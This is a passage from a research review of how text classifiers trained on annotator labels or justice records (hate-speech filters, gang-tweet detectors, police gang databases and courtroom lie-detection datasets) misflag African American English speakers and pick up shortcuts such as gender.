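The ratios come from unrounded rates. Black-aligned tweets had the higher rate in nine of the ten comparisons with a statistically significant difference. Expert annotators, who were feminist and anti-racism activists, labelled the Waseem dataset, but the classifier trained on it still marked Black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned tweets.

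The two groups use some words at different rates. The n-word in its "-a" spelling appeared in about 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "b*tch" in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively. In a second experiment, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same one of these words, which should have eliminated the gaps if word choice fully explained them.

Some gaps nearly disappeared among tweets containing the same word. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset flagged nearly every tweet with the n-word in both groups, labeling 57.8% of the Black-aligned tweets and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech and most of the rest as offensive. The Founta classifier also flagged nearly all of these tweets. Other gaps persisted. The Waseem and Hovy classifier labeled 14.7% of the Black-aligned tweets with the n-word as sexist, compared with 10.0% of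 the white-aligned ones. Among tweets with "b*tch", the Founta classifier labeled 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech, a larger ratio than in the first experiment, although it labeled nearly all the others as abusive.

The published rates also give a rough estimate of how much the two words contribute to the gaps between the groups. In the Davidson dataset's results, the n-word accounts for about 1.2 points of the 3-point gap in hate-speech rates. The two words together account for about 2 points of the 11-point gap in "offensive" rates, if few tweets contain both. Most of the "offensive" gap must come from something else, possibly including other swear words that the experiment did not control for.

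Word choice is not a complete defence of the classifier. Davidson and colleagues point out that African Americans typically use the "-a" spelling innocuously. A classifier that flags nearly every tweet containing that spelling will wrongly flag the people who use it most, even if it treats all users of the spelling alike. The objection would succeed if the flagged tweets really were abusive more often in one group. Neither experiment can rule this out, because the tweets had no independent labels. The dialect model might also have relied on some of the same words as the classifiers, which would exaggerate the gap.

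### Vocabulary and grammar

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to find out which features of African American English (AAE) lead classifiers to flag tweets. They used BERT, then a standard language model, to train one classifier on the Davidson dataset and another on the Founta dataset, and ran both on 50,000 tweets that were very likely to be in AAE. The Davidson classifier marked 28% of the tweets as offensive, and the Founta classifier marked 20% as abusive.

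For about 6,000 of these tweets, the researchers replaced swear words with milder words of similar meaning. This cut the share marked offensive from 96% to 64% and the share marked abusive from 68% to 51%. The share that the Founta classifier labeled hateful fell from 28% to 5.5%. Swear words thus explain a large part of the flags on these tweets, but the reworded versions were still more than twice as likely to be marked offensive as AAE tweets in general. For instance, one classifier still marked "Nah you my man bruh" as offensive, and the other marked it as abusive. Poor substitutions may explain some of the remaining flags, since only 78% of a sample of 50 tweets had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning.

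Harris and colleagues listed phrases typical of four categories of AAE grammar, including habitual *be* and multiple negation. The first classifier marked between 25% and 29% of the tweets in each category as offensive, about the same as for the whole sample. But this compares AAE tweets with other AAE tweets. A tweet without any of the listed phrases could still omit *is* or use AAE spelling, so the comparison would miss a penalty on the dialect as a whole. One category also had only 138 tweets. The result suggests that these phrases add little to the score of a tweet already full of AAE vocabulary, but it does not show how the same tweet would score in SAE.

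*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026), a review of moderation across languages and cultures, discusses a 2021 test of four hate-speech classifiers. All four handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but got only 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs right. The review attributes this to training data that contains plenty of harmless swearing but few slurs used in solidarity. Classifiers are therefore most likely to misjudge words that mainly one community uses harmlessly.

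### Audits from 2025

Two audits from November 2025 found similar gaps in later classifiers. In *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025), an independent researcher tested toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier trained on online comments, on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 SAE tweets. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for SAE, a reported ratio of 1.8. For "identity hate", the AAE average was 8.8 times as high. The gap was much smaller for "threat", the category closest to a crime, which averaged 0.0076 for AAE and 0.0057 for SAE.

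Ghimire also calculated FPRs and found a higher rate for AAE at every threshold except the extremes. This calculation assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, which cannot be entirely true. The two sets of tweets also had different content, so the audit has the same weakness as the first Davidson experiment. It adds evidence that the gap appears in a classifier people actually use, but it does not show what causes the gap.

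The other audit has better labels, because only African American annotators who speak AAE judged the tweets with many AAE features. Errors on those tweets are therefore departures from how AAE speakers read them. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that identify emotions in text, using 875 tweets from Los Angeles. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, labeled as angry 25% of the non-angry tweets with few or no AAE features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI language model, had a false positive rate for anger 2.8 times as high on AAE, and it missed joy four times as often.

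The n-word and the AAE use of "ass" for emphasis were more strongly linked to the programs' emotion labels than to the labels from AAE-speaking annotators. Annotators who did not speak AAE also relied on these words more than AAE speakers did. But the AAE speakers reported more anger overall, so the two groups disagreed partly about which tweets were angry.

The exact rates deserve some caution. Only three annotators spoke AAE, and a single person labelled about a quarter of the AAE tweets, whereas the other tweets had more than three annotators on average. For SpanEmo, the researchers counted anger as present at a score of 0.05, which helps explain the high FPR even for tweets with little AAE. The audit did not test a system that used anger as a sign of danger, but such a system would repeat this error, and an angry tone is not in itself a threat.

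### Moderation systems now in use

Current moderation systems include commercial classifier services, "guard models" that check chatbot prompts and responses, and general language models that follow written instructions. Common benchmarks provide little evidence of how these systems treat dialect. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compares general models and guard models using seven combined safety benchmarks, none of which is a dialect test. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful content, so results for one model are a poor guide to another.

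*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, August 2026) tested how dialect affects the filters that block requests to image generators for harmful pictures. Kim, Choi and Kim took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless requests in Standard American English and had a language model rewrite each one in five other varieties of English, including African American English. Because each rewrite asks for the same picture as the original, differences in what groups of writers ask for cannot explain a gap in how the filters treat the varieties.

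One open filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests written in SAE and 32.4% of those in AAE. It scored a request for a photo of a boy on a skateboard 0.05 in SAE and 0.92 in AAE. To check whether the filter was reacting to unfamiliar text in general, the researchers added enough typing errors to the SAE requests to change them about as much as the dialect had, as measured by a separate language model. The errors barely affected the false-positive rate, and the skateboard request with errors scored 0.04.

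OpenAI's moderation service, by contrast, wrongly flagged about five of the 2,400 harmless requests in SAE and about two in AAE, which is no meaningful difference. But it caught fewer of the harmful requests in AAE, 26.9% compared with 30.0% in SAE. Typing errors produced a drop about a third as large. Wrongful flags against AAE speakers are therefore not inevitable, although they are easier to avoid when a service misses 70% of harmful requests even in SAE.

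The main limitation is that no native speakers wrote or checked the requests. Some of the rewritten requests, with spellings such as "da" and "lil'", may be closer to a stereotype of AAE than to what people type. Image requests also differ from tweets and private messages.

In a further experiment from the same audit, Kim and colleagues trained a filter of the same design as NSFW-T on SAE requests alone. Its FPRs for the other varieties differed from its SAE rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The difference fell below 0.2 points when other varieties made up at least 1% of the training examples. Since each rewritten request kept the label of its original, a lack of examples was enough to cause the gap without biased labels. Harder tasks may need a larger share, because the harmful and harmless requests in this experiment came from separate collections and the filter could tell them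 apart almost perfectly.

Dialect also affects how general language models classify text. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six open models gave the AAE and SAE versions of a text different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of pairs. Sentiment classification is a different task from moderation, and a changed label is not always harsher.

Sabadin and colleagues argue that moderation systems both flag harmless messages and miss harmful ones because they judge how a message looks instead of what it does. They tested five open systems in eleven languages but did not include any dialect of English. In English, the guard model PolyGuard missed under 1% of hateful statements that contained no slurs or insults, but flagged 61% of harmless texts that resembled hate speech, such as replies that quoted it. A larger guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, flagged 26% of such texts and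 missed 9% of the hateful statements. Both models are built to check requests to chatbots, so this was not their usual task. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells behaviour-based detection, the approach they favour, and they state that they have not tested whether it would be fairer.

Their argument implies, and the OpenAI result supports, that a low FPR for AAE may mean either that a system interprets the dialect correctly or that it misses harm expressed in it. Raising the threshold to reduce wrongful flags against AAE speakers also leaves them less protected from abuse.

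### From annotators' labels to justice records

The mechanism should carry over to classifiers trained on justice records, because training works the same way regardless of who supplied the labels. How texts are selected can have a similar effect. Davidson and colleagues note that AAE is over-represented in the Davidson dataset because some of the search terms were common among AAE speakers on Twitter. In justice data, police attention can similarly cause some groups to be over-represented.

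The size of the effect does not carry over to classifiers trained on criminal-justice data. Swear words and reclaimed slurs directly influence whether a tweet is labeled offensive, but they have less to do with whether someone committed fraud or robbery. Even within one toxicity classifier, Ghimire's ratios ranged from 1.3 for "threat" to 8.8 for "identity hate". The effect also depends on the mix of examples. In the Davidson dataset, 77% of the tweets were labeled "offensive", and a collection of prison calls or seized messages could have a very different balance.

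Criminal-justice labels also often describe a person or a case rather than a single message. If a developer labels everything a convicted person wrote as criminal, thousands of ordinary messages will carry that label. Dialect could then be a stronger predictor than it is in tweets. It could also be a weaker one, or the classifier could even treat it as a sign of innocence, as might happen with assault arrests in Memphis.

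The two kinds of label also differ in how easily people can correct errors. An annotator who learns that a tweet is in AAE can reread it and change the label. Someone who knows the dialect can likewise reread a defendant's message and judge whether it contains a threat, but the message will often not reveal whether the defendant committed the crime.

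## Classifiers of gang-related tweets

Flagging a tweet for signs of gang violence comes closer to accusing its writer of a crime than flagging it as toxic does. Much of the research on classifiers that do this started with the Twitter account of Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old gang member in Chicago who died in gang violence in April 2014. Social workers, students and young Chicagoans labeled the tweets, rather than police or courts. The research is therefore evidence about how people label such tweets and what a classifier learns from the labeled tweets, but not about errors in justice records.

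### "Aggression" and "loss"

Barnes posted more than 27,000 tweets in her last two and a half years. *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (Patton, McKeown and colleagues, 2016) covers about 800 tweets by, to or about her, posted between the day a close friend died and about a week after her own death. Two young men from a Chicago neighbourhood with high rates of violence explained what each tweet meant. A social work team then sorted the tweets into 26 themes and later merged them into three labels.

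"Aggression" covers threats, insults, bragging, wariness of attack and challenges to authority. "Loss", which the team first called grief, covers sadness, loneliness and death, and in later work a friend's imprisonment. Everything else is labeled "other". "Aggression" would be a proxy label if used to find people planning violence, since most of what it covers is not a plan to hurt anyone.

The team tracks loss because grief can come before threats. *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth* (Patton, Rambow and colleagues, 2018), a later analysis of tweets from Chicago, reports more aggressive tweets in the two days after an expression of loss. An outreach worker who noticed the grief might be able to step in before the threats began.

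Outsiders often misread these tweets. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes how Columbia University hired two formerly gang-involved young men, one Black and one Latino, to interpret them. One tweet appeared to deny involvement in a killing, but the men recognised it as a lyric by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. Without their help, the team would have labelled many such lyrics as aggression. The men also found aggression that outsiders would have missed, such as a tweet that seemed to be about smoking marijuana but used a dead rival's name for the drug to insult the rival's gang.

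The two men sometimes disagreed, and Frey and colleagues doubt that every post has one correct meaning. This makes label errors harder to count than wrongful convictions, where there is a fact about who committed the crime.

### The 2018 dataset

Chang, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context*, expanded the collection to 4,936 tweets from Barnes, her most frequent contacts and other people in the same network. Annotators labelled 329 tweets (7%) as aggression, 734 (15%) as loss and 3,873 (78%) as other. Where two annotators labelled the same tweet, they agreed closely, with a kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.94 for aggression and 0.83 for loss. This shows that the annotators applied the labels consistently, but they could also have done so if they shared a misunderstanding.

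The researchers trained one neural network to detect aggression and another to detect loss. The best version also used the author's recent tweets and exchanges with other users, so identical words could get different scores depending on who wrote them. For aggression, its precision was 38.3% and its recall, the share of aggressive tweets that it caught, was 46.4%. At those rates, it would flag about 153 tweets correctly and 246 wrongly over the whole dataset, even though its false positive rate would be only about 5%.

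In one of the errors involving anger, a simpler classifier labelled a profane tweet about a friend's death as aggression, while the best version correctly labelled it as loss. The emotion classifiers that Dorn and colleagues tested made a related mistake with AAE.

Dialect probably helps this classifier less than one might expect, because the aggressive tweets and the others come from the same network. A grammatical form that everybody there uses will appear in both and does little to distinguish them. The network's speech is also more distinctive than AAE in general. Chang and colleagues gave their classifier word representations, lists of numbers that capture how a word is used, from different sources. Representations learned from the network's own tweets gave an average F1 of 0.67, while those learned from 1.1 million AAE tweets gave 0.61, slightly worse than random starting values. An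 annotator who speaks AAE but comes from another city might therefore misread these tweets too.

The researchers did not run the classifier on people outside the network, so its FPR for other AAE speakers is unknown.

### Why annotators and local experts disagreed

In a companion project, *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018) collected 1,851 tweets with pictures from 173 people connected to Barnes's network. Two social work students and two local experts labelled each tweet for aggression, loss and substance use. The experts were Black and Latino men and women who worked with violence prevention programmes in Chicago.

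Annotators disagreed most about aggression. At least one annotator saw it in 457 tweets, but a majority did in only 185 of them (40%). For loss, the figures were 397 and 308 (78%).

When the researchers went through a tenth of the disputed tweets with the experts, they found that most of the disagreements resulted from the experts' local knowledge. The most common reason was that an expert recognised somebody in the picture and knew their reputation, their gang, or whether they were dead or in prison. Less often, an expert recognised a place, such as a house where people sold drugs. Experts also saw more aggression than students did in hand signs that insulted a particular gang, but they considered a raised middle finger neutral where students had found it aggressive.

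None of this would help a person who knows only the dialect. Label bias is plausible here because crowdworkers judged AAE tweets less harshly once they knew the tweets were in AAE, but Blandfort and colleagues had no second community for comparison.

Their training rule preserved some of the disputed readings. A tweet counted as aggressive if even one annotator had said so, because the system was meant to pick out tweets for social workers to read, and the researchers did not want it to miss important ones. A student's mistake could remain in the labels even if both experts rejected it. In the classifier that used words and emojis, the middle-finger emoji had the largest weight for aggression. People may use the emoji differently from the gesture, and the researchers did not check whether students' mistakes explained the weight, but one would expect such mistakes to produce a feature like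 this.

### Grieving circles against the whole of Chicago

In *Understanding Lexical Biases When Identifying Gang-Related Social Media Communications*, Murthy, Caramanis and Rudra (2023) instead tried to find people affected by gang violence so that counsellors, mediators or training programmes could offer them help.

Their positive examples were tweets connected to two Chicago teenagers who died in gang violence, Barnes and Lamanta Reese. They began with tweets that either teenager wrote, retweeted or was mentioned in, 819 for Barnes and 708 for Reese. They then added about 2,800 tweets by the people who mentioned the two most often. They labeled every tweet positive, whether it was a threat, a farewell or an everyday remark, even though social workers had already sorted the Barnes tweets into aggression, loss and other.

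The negative examples were about 48,000 random tweets from the Chicago area, posted in August and September 2017. The researchers did not know whether gang violence had affected the people who wrote them.

The two classes differ in far more than exposure to violence. The positive tweets come from a few young people in particular neighbourhoods, many of whom write in AAE, while the negative ones come from people of every age and background across the city. Some also differ in date, since the tweets around Barnes are more than three years older. A classifier can use any of these differences to tell the classes apart, and nothing in the training data penalises it for relying on them instead of on exposure to violence.

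Suppose, to use invented figures, that 80% of the positive tweets and 5% of the random ones are in AAE. A program that flagged all AAE tweets, and only those, regardless of content would catch about 3,440 of the 4,300 positive tweets and wrongly flag 2,400 of the 48,000 random ones. Its recall would be 80% and its precision 59%. Its overall FPR would be only 5%, but 100% for AAE tweets and zero for all others.

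The same program would have failed if the random tweets had instead come from AAE speakers of similar age in similar neighbourhoods. Such matched negatives are therefore a standard remedy.

### What the three tests measured

Murthy and colleagues tried several kinds of classifier, judged logistic regression the strongest, and tested it in three ways. In the first test, the training data included other tweets by the same people. In the second, they left all of one person's tweets out of the training data and tested the classifier on those. In the third, they trained it on tweets from one teenager's circle and tested it on tweets from the other's. They also tested flagging any tweet that contained a word from a list that annotators associate with aggression and loss, such as "opps" and "funeral".

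| Positive test tweets | Classifier precision | Classifier recall | Word list precision | Word list recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tweets by people in the training set | 84% | 42% | 8% | 43% |
| Tweets by a person held out of training | 48% | 32% | 3% | 40% |
| Tweets from the other teenager's circle | 93% | 20% | 17% | 42% |

The classifier's recall falls by half between the first test and the third, so much of what it learned must have been particular to the people in the training set, perhaps their friends' names or favourite phrases. The features that carried over are common to both circles. They could be expressions of grief or talk of gangs, but they could equally be AAE or the slang of Chicago teenagers.

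Precision seems to recover in the third test, which the researchers attribute partly to the lower recall. The main reason is that positive tweets made up a larger share of the third test, about 18% compared with about 4% in the second, judging from the sizes of the datasets. Even the word list, which does not depend on the training data, rises from 3% to 17% precision while its recall hardly changes. A real search of Twitter would contain a much smaller share of positive tweets, so precision would be lower than in any of these tests.

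It is also hard to tell from these figures whose tweets are wrongly flagged. In the first test, 84% precision corresponds to about 69 wrongful flags among 9,600 random tweets, an FPR of 0.7%. If 480 of those tweets were in AAE and the classifier wrongly flagged 48 of them, along with 21 of the other 9,120, the FPR would be 10% for AAE and 0.2% for everything else, with the same precision and recall.

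### Important words and common words

Murthy and colleagues suspected that dialect was influencing the classifier's decisions. To check, they switched to a random forest, which combines many decision trees, because it allowed them to measure how much each word contributed to the decisions. They ranked the 7,500 most important words, divided them into groups of 150, and counted how often each group appeared in 1.1 million tweets in African American English (AAE). The groups of more important words appeared more often in these tweets.

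This finding gives reason to suspect that the classifier relied on dialect, but the same result could appear even if it did not. The researchers did not count the same words in tweets by people who do not write in AAE, and words such as "like" and "lol" are common in most people's tweets, including those in AAE. Rare words also have little chance to become important, because they affect few tweets. Finally, the importance score does not show direction, so an important word may count as evidence *against* the positive label.

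The study did not measure the FPR on innocent AAE speakers. It could have tested this more directly by running the classifier on the 1.1 million AAE tweets, which would have given a rough estimate because most of the writers presumably had no connection with gang violence in Chicago. Murthy and colleagues say that the effect of language needs further evaluation before anyone uses the classifier. They still call the method fairer in their conclusion, but the published results do not support that claim for dialect.

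The claim makes more sense as a description of the label. The researchers avoided criminality as a label and say they chose people without known criminal records, so that nobody could treat a prediction as a sign of crime. Being wrongly labelled "affected by gang violence" is less damaging than being wrongly labelled a "gang member", but renaming the label does not change which features predict it. If the classifier has learned to recognise AAE, it will flag the same people under either name.

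### Labelling accounts as gang members

Murthy and colleagues were reacting to earlier work that labelled people as gang members. In *Finding Street Gang Members on Twitter*, Balasuriya, Wijeratne and colleagues (2016) wanted to help police watch gangs online. They searched profiles for hashtags such as #FreeDaGuys, which people use to support friends in jail, and searched the networks of murdered rappers and of accounts they had already found. They then checked each profile for guns, piles of cash, hand signs and threatening slang, and labelled 400 accounts as belonging to gang members.

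Murthy and colleagues give an example that suggests reasonable analysts could disagree with the researchers' judgements, though the researchers believed that any reasonable analyst would agree. One user's profile had pictures of someone with stacks of money, a caption naming the Bloods, a well-known gang, and tweets containing the word "gang". But the captions expressed a longing to see the person in the pictures again, so that person was probably not the user, and a list of gangs in the user's likely area did not include the Bloods.

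The method is also partly circular. The researchers based their labels partly on threatening slang and pictures of guns, then gave the classifier words and descriptions of pictures as features. Because there was no independent evidence of who belonged to a gang, the test results measure how well the classifier reproduces the researchers' impressions.

In one respect, however, the 2016 dataset is better designed than the 2023 one. Of its 2,865 accounts labelled as non-members, 2,000 came from a random sample of US users, but the other 865 came from the same hashtag searches as the gang accounts. Many of these 865 belonged to relatives, friends and neighbours who mourned the same people and swore about the police, so a classifier cannot separate them from gang members merely by a difference in language.

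The best classifier that worked on all the accounts had a precision of 88%, a recall of 64% and a false positive rate of 1.2%, or about 35 accounts wrongly flagged. Balasuriya and colleagues do not report how many of these were among the 865 accounts of people who sound like gang members but are not. If all of them were, the false positive rate for that group would be 4%. They also do not break down the results by dialect.

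Even a false positive rate (FPR) of 1.2% can produce more wrongful flags than correct ones when few of the accounts searched belong to gang members. The researchers ran their best classifier on 24,162 accounts from Los Angeles and the South Side of Chicago, and examined only those it flagged. Some of the flagged accounts (the researchers do not report how many) used the same swear words and emojis as gang members but showed no other sign of belonging to a gang. If 1% of the 24,162 accounts belonged to gang members, a classifier with a recall of 64% and an FPR of 1.2% would make about 155 correct flags and 285 wrongful ones. Its precision would drop from 88% to about 35%.

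### Police gang databases as a source of labels

All these researchers made their own labels. A police force training a gang classifier could instead take labels from its gang database, and official reviews of three such databases show what those labels would be like.

Police across California share a database called CalGang. The California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016) reported that the database listed more than 150,000 people, of whom 65% were Hispanic, 21% Black and 8% white. An officer could usually add someone who met two criteria from a list. Among people's initial entries, 44% cited being seen with known gang members, 30% spending time in gang areas, and 25% wearing gang dress. Someone who lived in such an area and had a cousin in a gang could meet two of these criteria without committing a crime. A text classifier trained on those entries would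 partly learn how people in certain neighbourhoods talk.

Many entries also failed to meet the database's own standards. The auditor checked the records of 100 people and found inadequate support for including 13 of them, and for 131 (23%) of the 563 criteria recorded against the full 100. One man was in CalGang for admitting gang membership when he was booked into jail, although his file showed that he had denied it. The database listed 42 people as less than a year old when police added them, and 28 of these were recorded as having admitted to being gang members.

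The audit does not establish label bias, because an unsupported entry may still be correct and the auditor did not break down the errors by race. The Sonoma County Sheriff's Office, one of the four agencies audited, rejected the findings. Police officials also argued that being in CalGang had little effect on people, because an entry only points to arrest reports and other documents, which officers must consult before they act. A training set that used the entries as labels but left out the documents would lack that safeguard.

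Chicago's records were more scattered. In its *Review of Chicago Police Department's "Gang Database"* (2019), the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General found them spread across many forms and systems, with no single database. In a follow-up, the office recalled that the police had no way to tell people they were on record as gang members, no appeals process and no regular removal of outdated entries. The records named 134,242 people, 95% of them Black or Hispanic, according to StateScoop. Some officers had entered "scum bag" or "black" as a person's occupation. Outside bodies, including immigration officials and schools, had consulted the data more than a million times in a decade, ProPublica reported, so a wrong entry could affect someone's dealings with institutions other than the police.

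London's Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Violence Matrix after the 2011 riots to identify people at risk of committing or suffering gang violence. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated it in 2018. The ICO's *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix* reports that the force was using the database unlawfully, in part because it did not properly distinguish victims from offenders. The resulting harm disproportionately affected young Black men. Local Government Lawyer reported that the ICO also criticised the lack of an equality assessment and of effective central oversight. According to the BBC's *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*, the force removed 374 people but maintained that the Matrix had "saved lives". It later abandoned the database.

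A text classifier would be seriously flawed if its labels came from a database that mixes victims with offenders. Messages from people who had been attacked or bereaved would enter the training set as examples of how gang members write. The labels would also merge "loss" with "aggression", which the Chicago annotators had good reason to keep separate.

Some criminologists have more confidence in police data on gangs. *A human-machine partnered approach for identifying social media signals*, a study of grief in Chicago's gang territories, cites Scott Decker and David Pyrooz, who argue that anyone who calls police measures of gangs unreliable must now prove it. The study used a police list of gang factions and their territories, but checked it with residents and local organisations. Decker and Pyrooz may well be right about totals and trends, since a city can have a roughly accurate count of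 its gang members while listing many of the wrong people. But a classifier learns from the individual entries, and the audits supply much of the proof that those are unreliable.

### Outreach and policing

The Columbia researchers want their classifiers to direct help to young people. Violence outreach workers already read social media by hand to find conflicts they can calm, and Blandfort and colleagues report that outreach workers in Chicago asked for a computer system. Frey and colleagues decided to share their data and methods with community organisations and not with police, citing evidence that police surveillance and selective enforcement lead to more arrests and imprisonment of people of colour. They also argue that residents would stop trusting outreach workers whose information led to arrests.

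Social workers and detectives could both use a model that scores tweets for "aggression". Frey and colleagues concede that police could use their data and methods. The project's position was less firm in 2016, when the team planned to offer its tools to "government and community organizations". Chang and colleagues leave violence prevention groups to decide when to involve the police. They published their code but release the tweet identifiers only to researchers who sign an agreement on their use. Blandfort and colleagues withheld their tweets and pictures. These restrictions protect the people in the datasets, but a police force could still collect its own tweets and copy the method.

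Members of the same group later warned in *Meet Them Where They Are* (Patton, Mathiyazhagan and Landau, 2021) that systems could set young people on a path to prison by misreading their posts as violent.

Purpose still matters, because the right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does. An outreach worker who follows up a wrongful flag may waste an afternoon, or offer condolences to someone who was quoting a song. Such a system can reasonably flag generously, as Blandfort and colleagues intended. Balasuriya and colleagues, who had police in mind, argued for the opposite and were willing to miss gang members to avoid labelling innocent people. If a police force adopted an outreach classifier without raising its threshold, it would also flag generously. With Chang and colleagues' best model, more than half of the tweets flagged as aggressive would not be aggressive.

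## Lie detectors trained on verdicts and grooming detectors trained on stings

Some lie-detection researchers train classifiers on courtroom clips and use the verdicts as labels. Many researchers working on online grooming detection use chats from stings that ended in convictions. Unlike the research on Chicago tweets, both fields take their labels from the justice system, so they offer evidence on how a justice record becomes a label and what a classifier learns from it. The clearest finding comes from video rather than text and concerns gender, not dialect.

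### How a verdict becomes a label

The standard courtroom dataset is the Real-life Trial dataset, which researchers at the University of Michigan released in 2015. It has 121 clips of 56 people, with 61 clips labelled deceptive and 60 truthful. The clips average 28 seconds and their transcripts 66 words. Most clips come from public recordings of trials, some of them famous. Others come from police interrogations and the website of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data* (Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2022) explains how the labels relate to the case outcomes.

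| Speaker | Label |
|---|---|
| Defendant whom the court found guilty | Deceptive |
| Witness who testified in favour of a guilty suspect | Deceptive |
| Witness whose testimony the police verified | Truthful |
| Guilty suspect, on facts the police verified | Truthful |
| Acquitted defendant | Truthful |
| Exonerated person | Truthful |

A verdict settles whether the prosecution proved a charge, not whether each sentence of testimony was true. A guilty defendant may say many true things in 28 seconds, and an acquitted one may have lied successfully. A mother who testifies that her guilty son was at home may be thinking of the wrong evening rather than lying. Guilty verdicts can also be wrong. Courts had convicted the exonerated speakers, so if the researchers had collected the clips a few years earlier, those speakers' denials could have entered the dataset as lies.

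Şen and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know for certain whether every clip is truthful, so they label people instead, counting a speaker as deceptive if the trial ended in a guilty verdict. This gives 24 deceptive and 35 truthful speakers (they count 59 people, not 56). The labels match the verdicts more closely as a result, but are less closely tied to whether any particular statement was true.

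Baldivas and colleagues (2025) take the same approach further in *LegalEye*, a larger dataset with clips of 255 English speakers, including those from Real-life Trial. If a guilty person talks about something unrelated to the crime, they label the clip deceptive, on the theory that keeping up a normal conversation while hiding guilt is emotional deception. This makes the label close to "guilty person talking". They acknowledge that their labels reflect a legal outcome and not verified truth, and cite research that estimates an error rate of about 6% among convictions leading to imprisonment.

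Jurors also base their verdicts partly on whether they believe the speaker, and Baldivas and colleagues cite research showing that race, gender and social status influence that judgement. If jurors distrust a way of speaking, their distrust affects the verdict and therefore the label. A classifier that learned to associate that way of speaking with lying would look accurate when tested against other verdicts. This would be label bias in the strict sense, but its size in the courtroom datasets is unknown.

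Some tr 

Some trials allow better labels. Fornaciari and Poesio (2011), in *Lexical vs. Surface Features in Deceptive Language*, used transcripts of Italian trials for calumny and false testimony, where lying is itself the crime. The judge's written ruling identifies the lies, so researchers could mark individual utterances as true, false or uncertain. These labels still depend on the court being right. But one defendant can supply both true and false utterances, so dialect is a much weaker clue to the label than if everything a guilty person said counted as a lie.

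### The gender shortcut

By 2022, published lie detectors had reached up to 99% accuracy on Real-life Trial. Mambreyan, Punskaya and Gunes (2022), in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, suspected that the classifiers were relying on a flaw in the data. Clips of women were far more likely than clips of men to be labelled "deceptive". The counts by clip below come from Mambreyan's project summary, *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection*, and the counts by person come from Şen and colleagues.

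| | Clips | Clips labelled deceptive | People labelled deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 76 | 49 (64.5%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Men | 45 | 12 (26.7%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |

The rule "women lie and men tell the truth" classifies 82 of the 121 clips correctly, or 68%. It also flags all 27 truthful clips of women as lies, but none of the 33 truthful clips of men.

To test how well sex alone predicted the lie and truth labels, Mambreyan and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the speaker's sex from the video, then counted every "female" as a lie and every "male" as the truth. Using features that track movement, this classifier was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for one trained on the real labels with the same features.

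The fake lie detector did worse than the one trained on real labels on a second measure, AUC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random deceptive clip above a random truthful one. Guesswork gives 50%. The fake detector's AUC was 59.3% and the other's was 69.3%, so the latter had learned something besides gender, though not necessarily anything about lying. The results were similar with hand-annotated facial expressions. Across seven learning algorithms, the fake detectors reached 60% to 65% accuracy and those trained on real labels 72% to 78%. Leading methods did no better than chance when Mambreyan and colleagues applied them to a dataset without the bias.

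Camara, Maul and colleagues (2022), in *Can lies be faked?*, confirmed the skew in a cleaned version of the dataset with 110 clips, and their results may contain a further sign of the shortcut. They trained a video classifier on the courtroom clips and tested it on Box of Lies, a set of clips from a television game in which celebrities bluff about hidden objects. Accuracy fell from 68.6% on the courtroom clips to 44.1% on the game clips, worse than a coin toss. The link with gender is reversed in the game clips, with 53% of women's clips truthful but only 40% of men's. The rule "women lie and men tell the truth" would be right for 40 of the 93 game clips, or 43%, and the classifier was right for 41. This is what one would expect if the classifier had followed the rule, but similar totals do not prove that it did, and the drop could also reflect the difference between bluffing for fun and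 lying in court.

The skew is much smaller when counted by person, because a few speakers appear in many clips. Camara and colleagues found one person in 21 of the 110 clips. By person, the gender rule would be right for 34 of 59 speakers, while calling everybody truthful would be right for 35. Gender alone therefore cannot explain the best result that Şen and colleagues report, an accuracy of 83% by person. That figure is still weak, because the researchers tried dozens of combinations of features and algorithms, and with 59 people, each person accounts for 1.7 percentage points.

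The skew came from the choice of clips and does not show that courts disbelieve women. Mambreyan and colleagues' experiment shows that the way researchers assembled the examples linked labels taken from justice outcomes to a group, strongly enough for a classifier to use the link. The same thing could happen with text if a developer took 5,000 messages from one talkative defendant and ten from each of the others, and counting defendants by group would not reveal the problem.

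### What the transcripts add

Words alone predicted the verdict only weakly. The best text classifier that Şen and colleagues trained on hand-made transcripts classified 38 of 59 speakers correctly (64.4%), three more than it would have by labelling everyone truthful.

They then replaced those transcripts with automatic ones, which had about 60 errors for every 100 words and also included the interviewer's speech. The best result rose to 71.8%, or about four more people classified correctly, when accuracy should have fallen. The rise could easily be luck in such a small dataset. The classifier could also have been responding to the situation, since a prosecutor cross-examining a defendant uses different words from someone interviewing an exonerated man.

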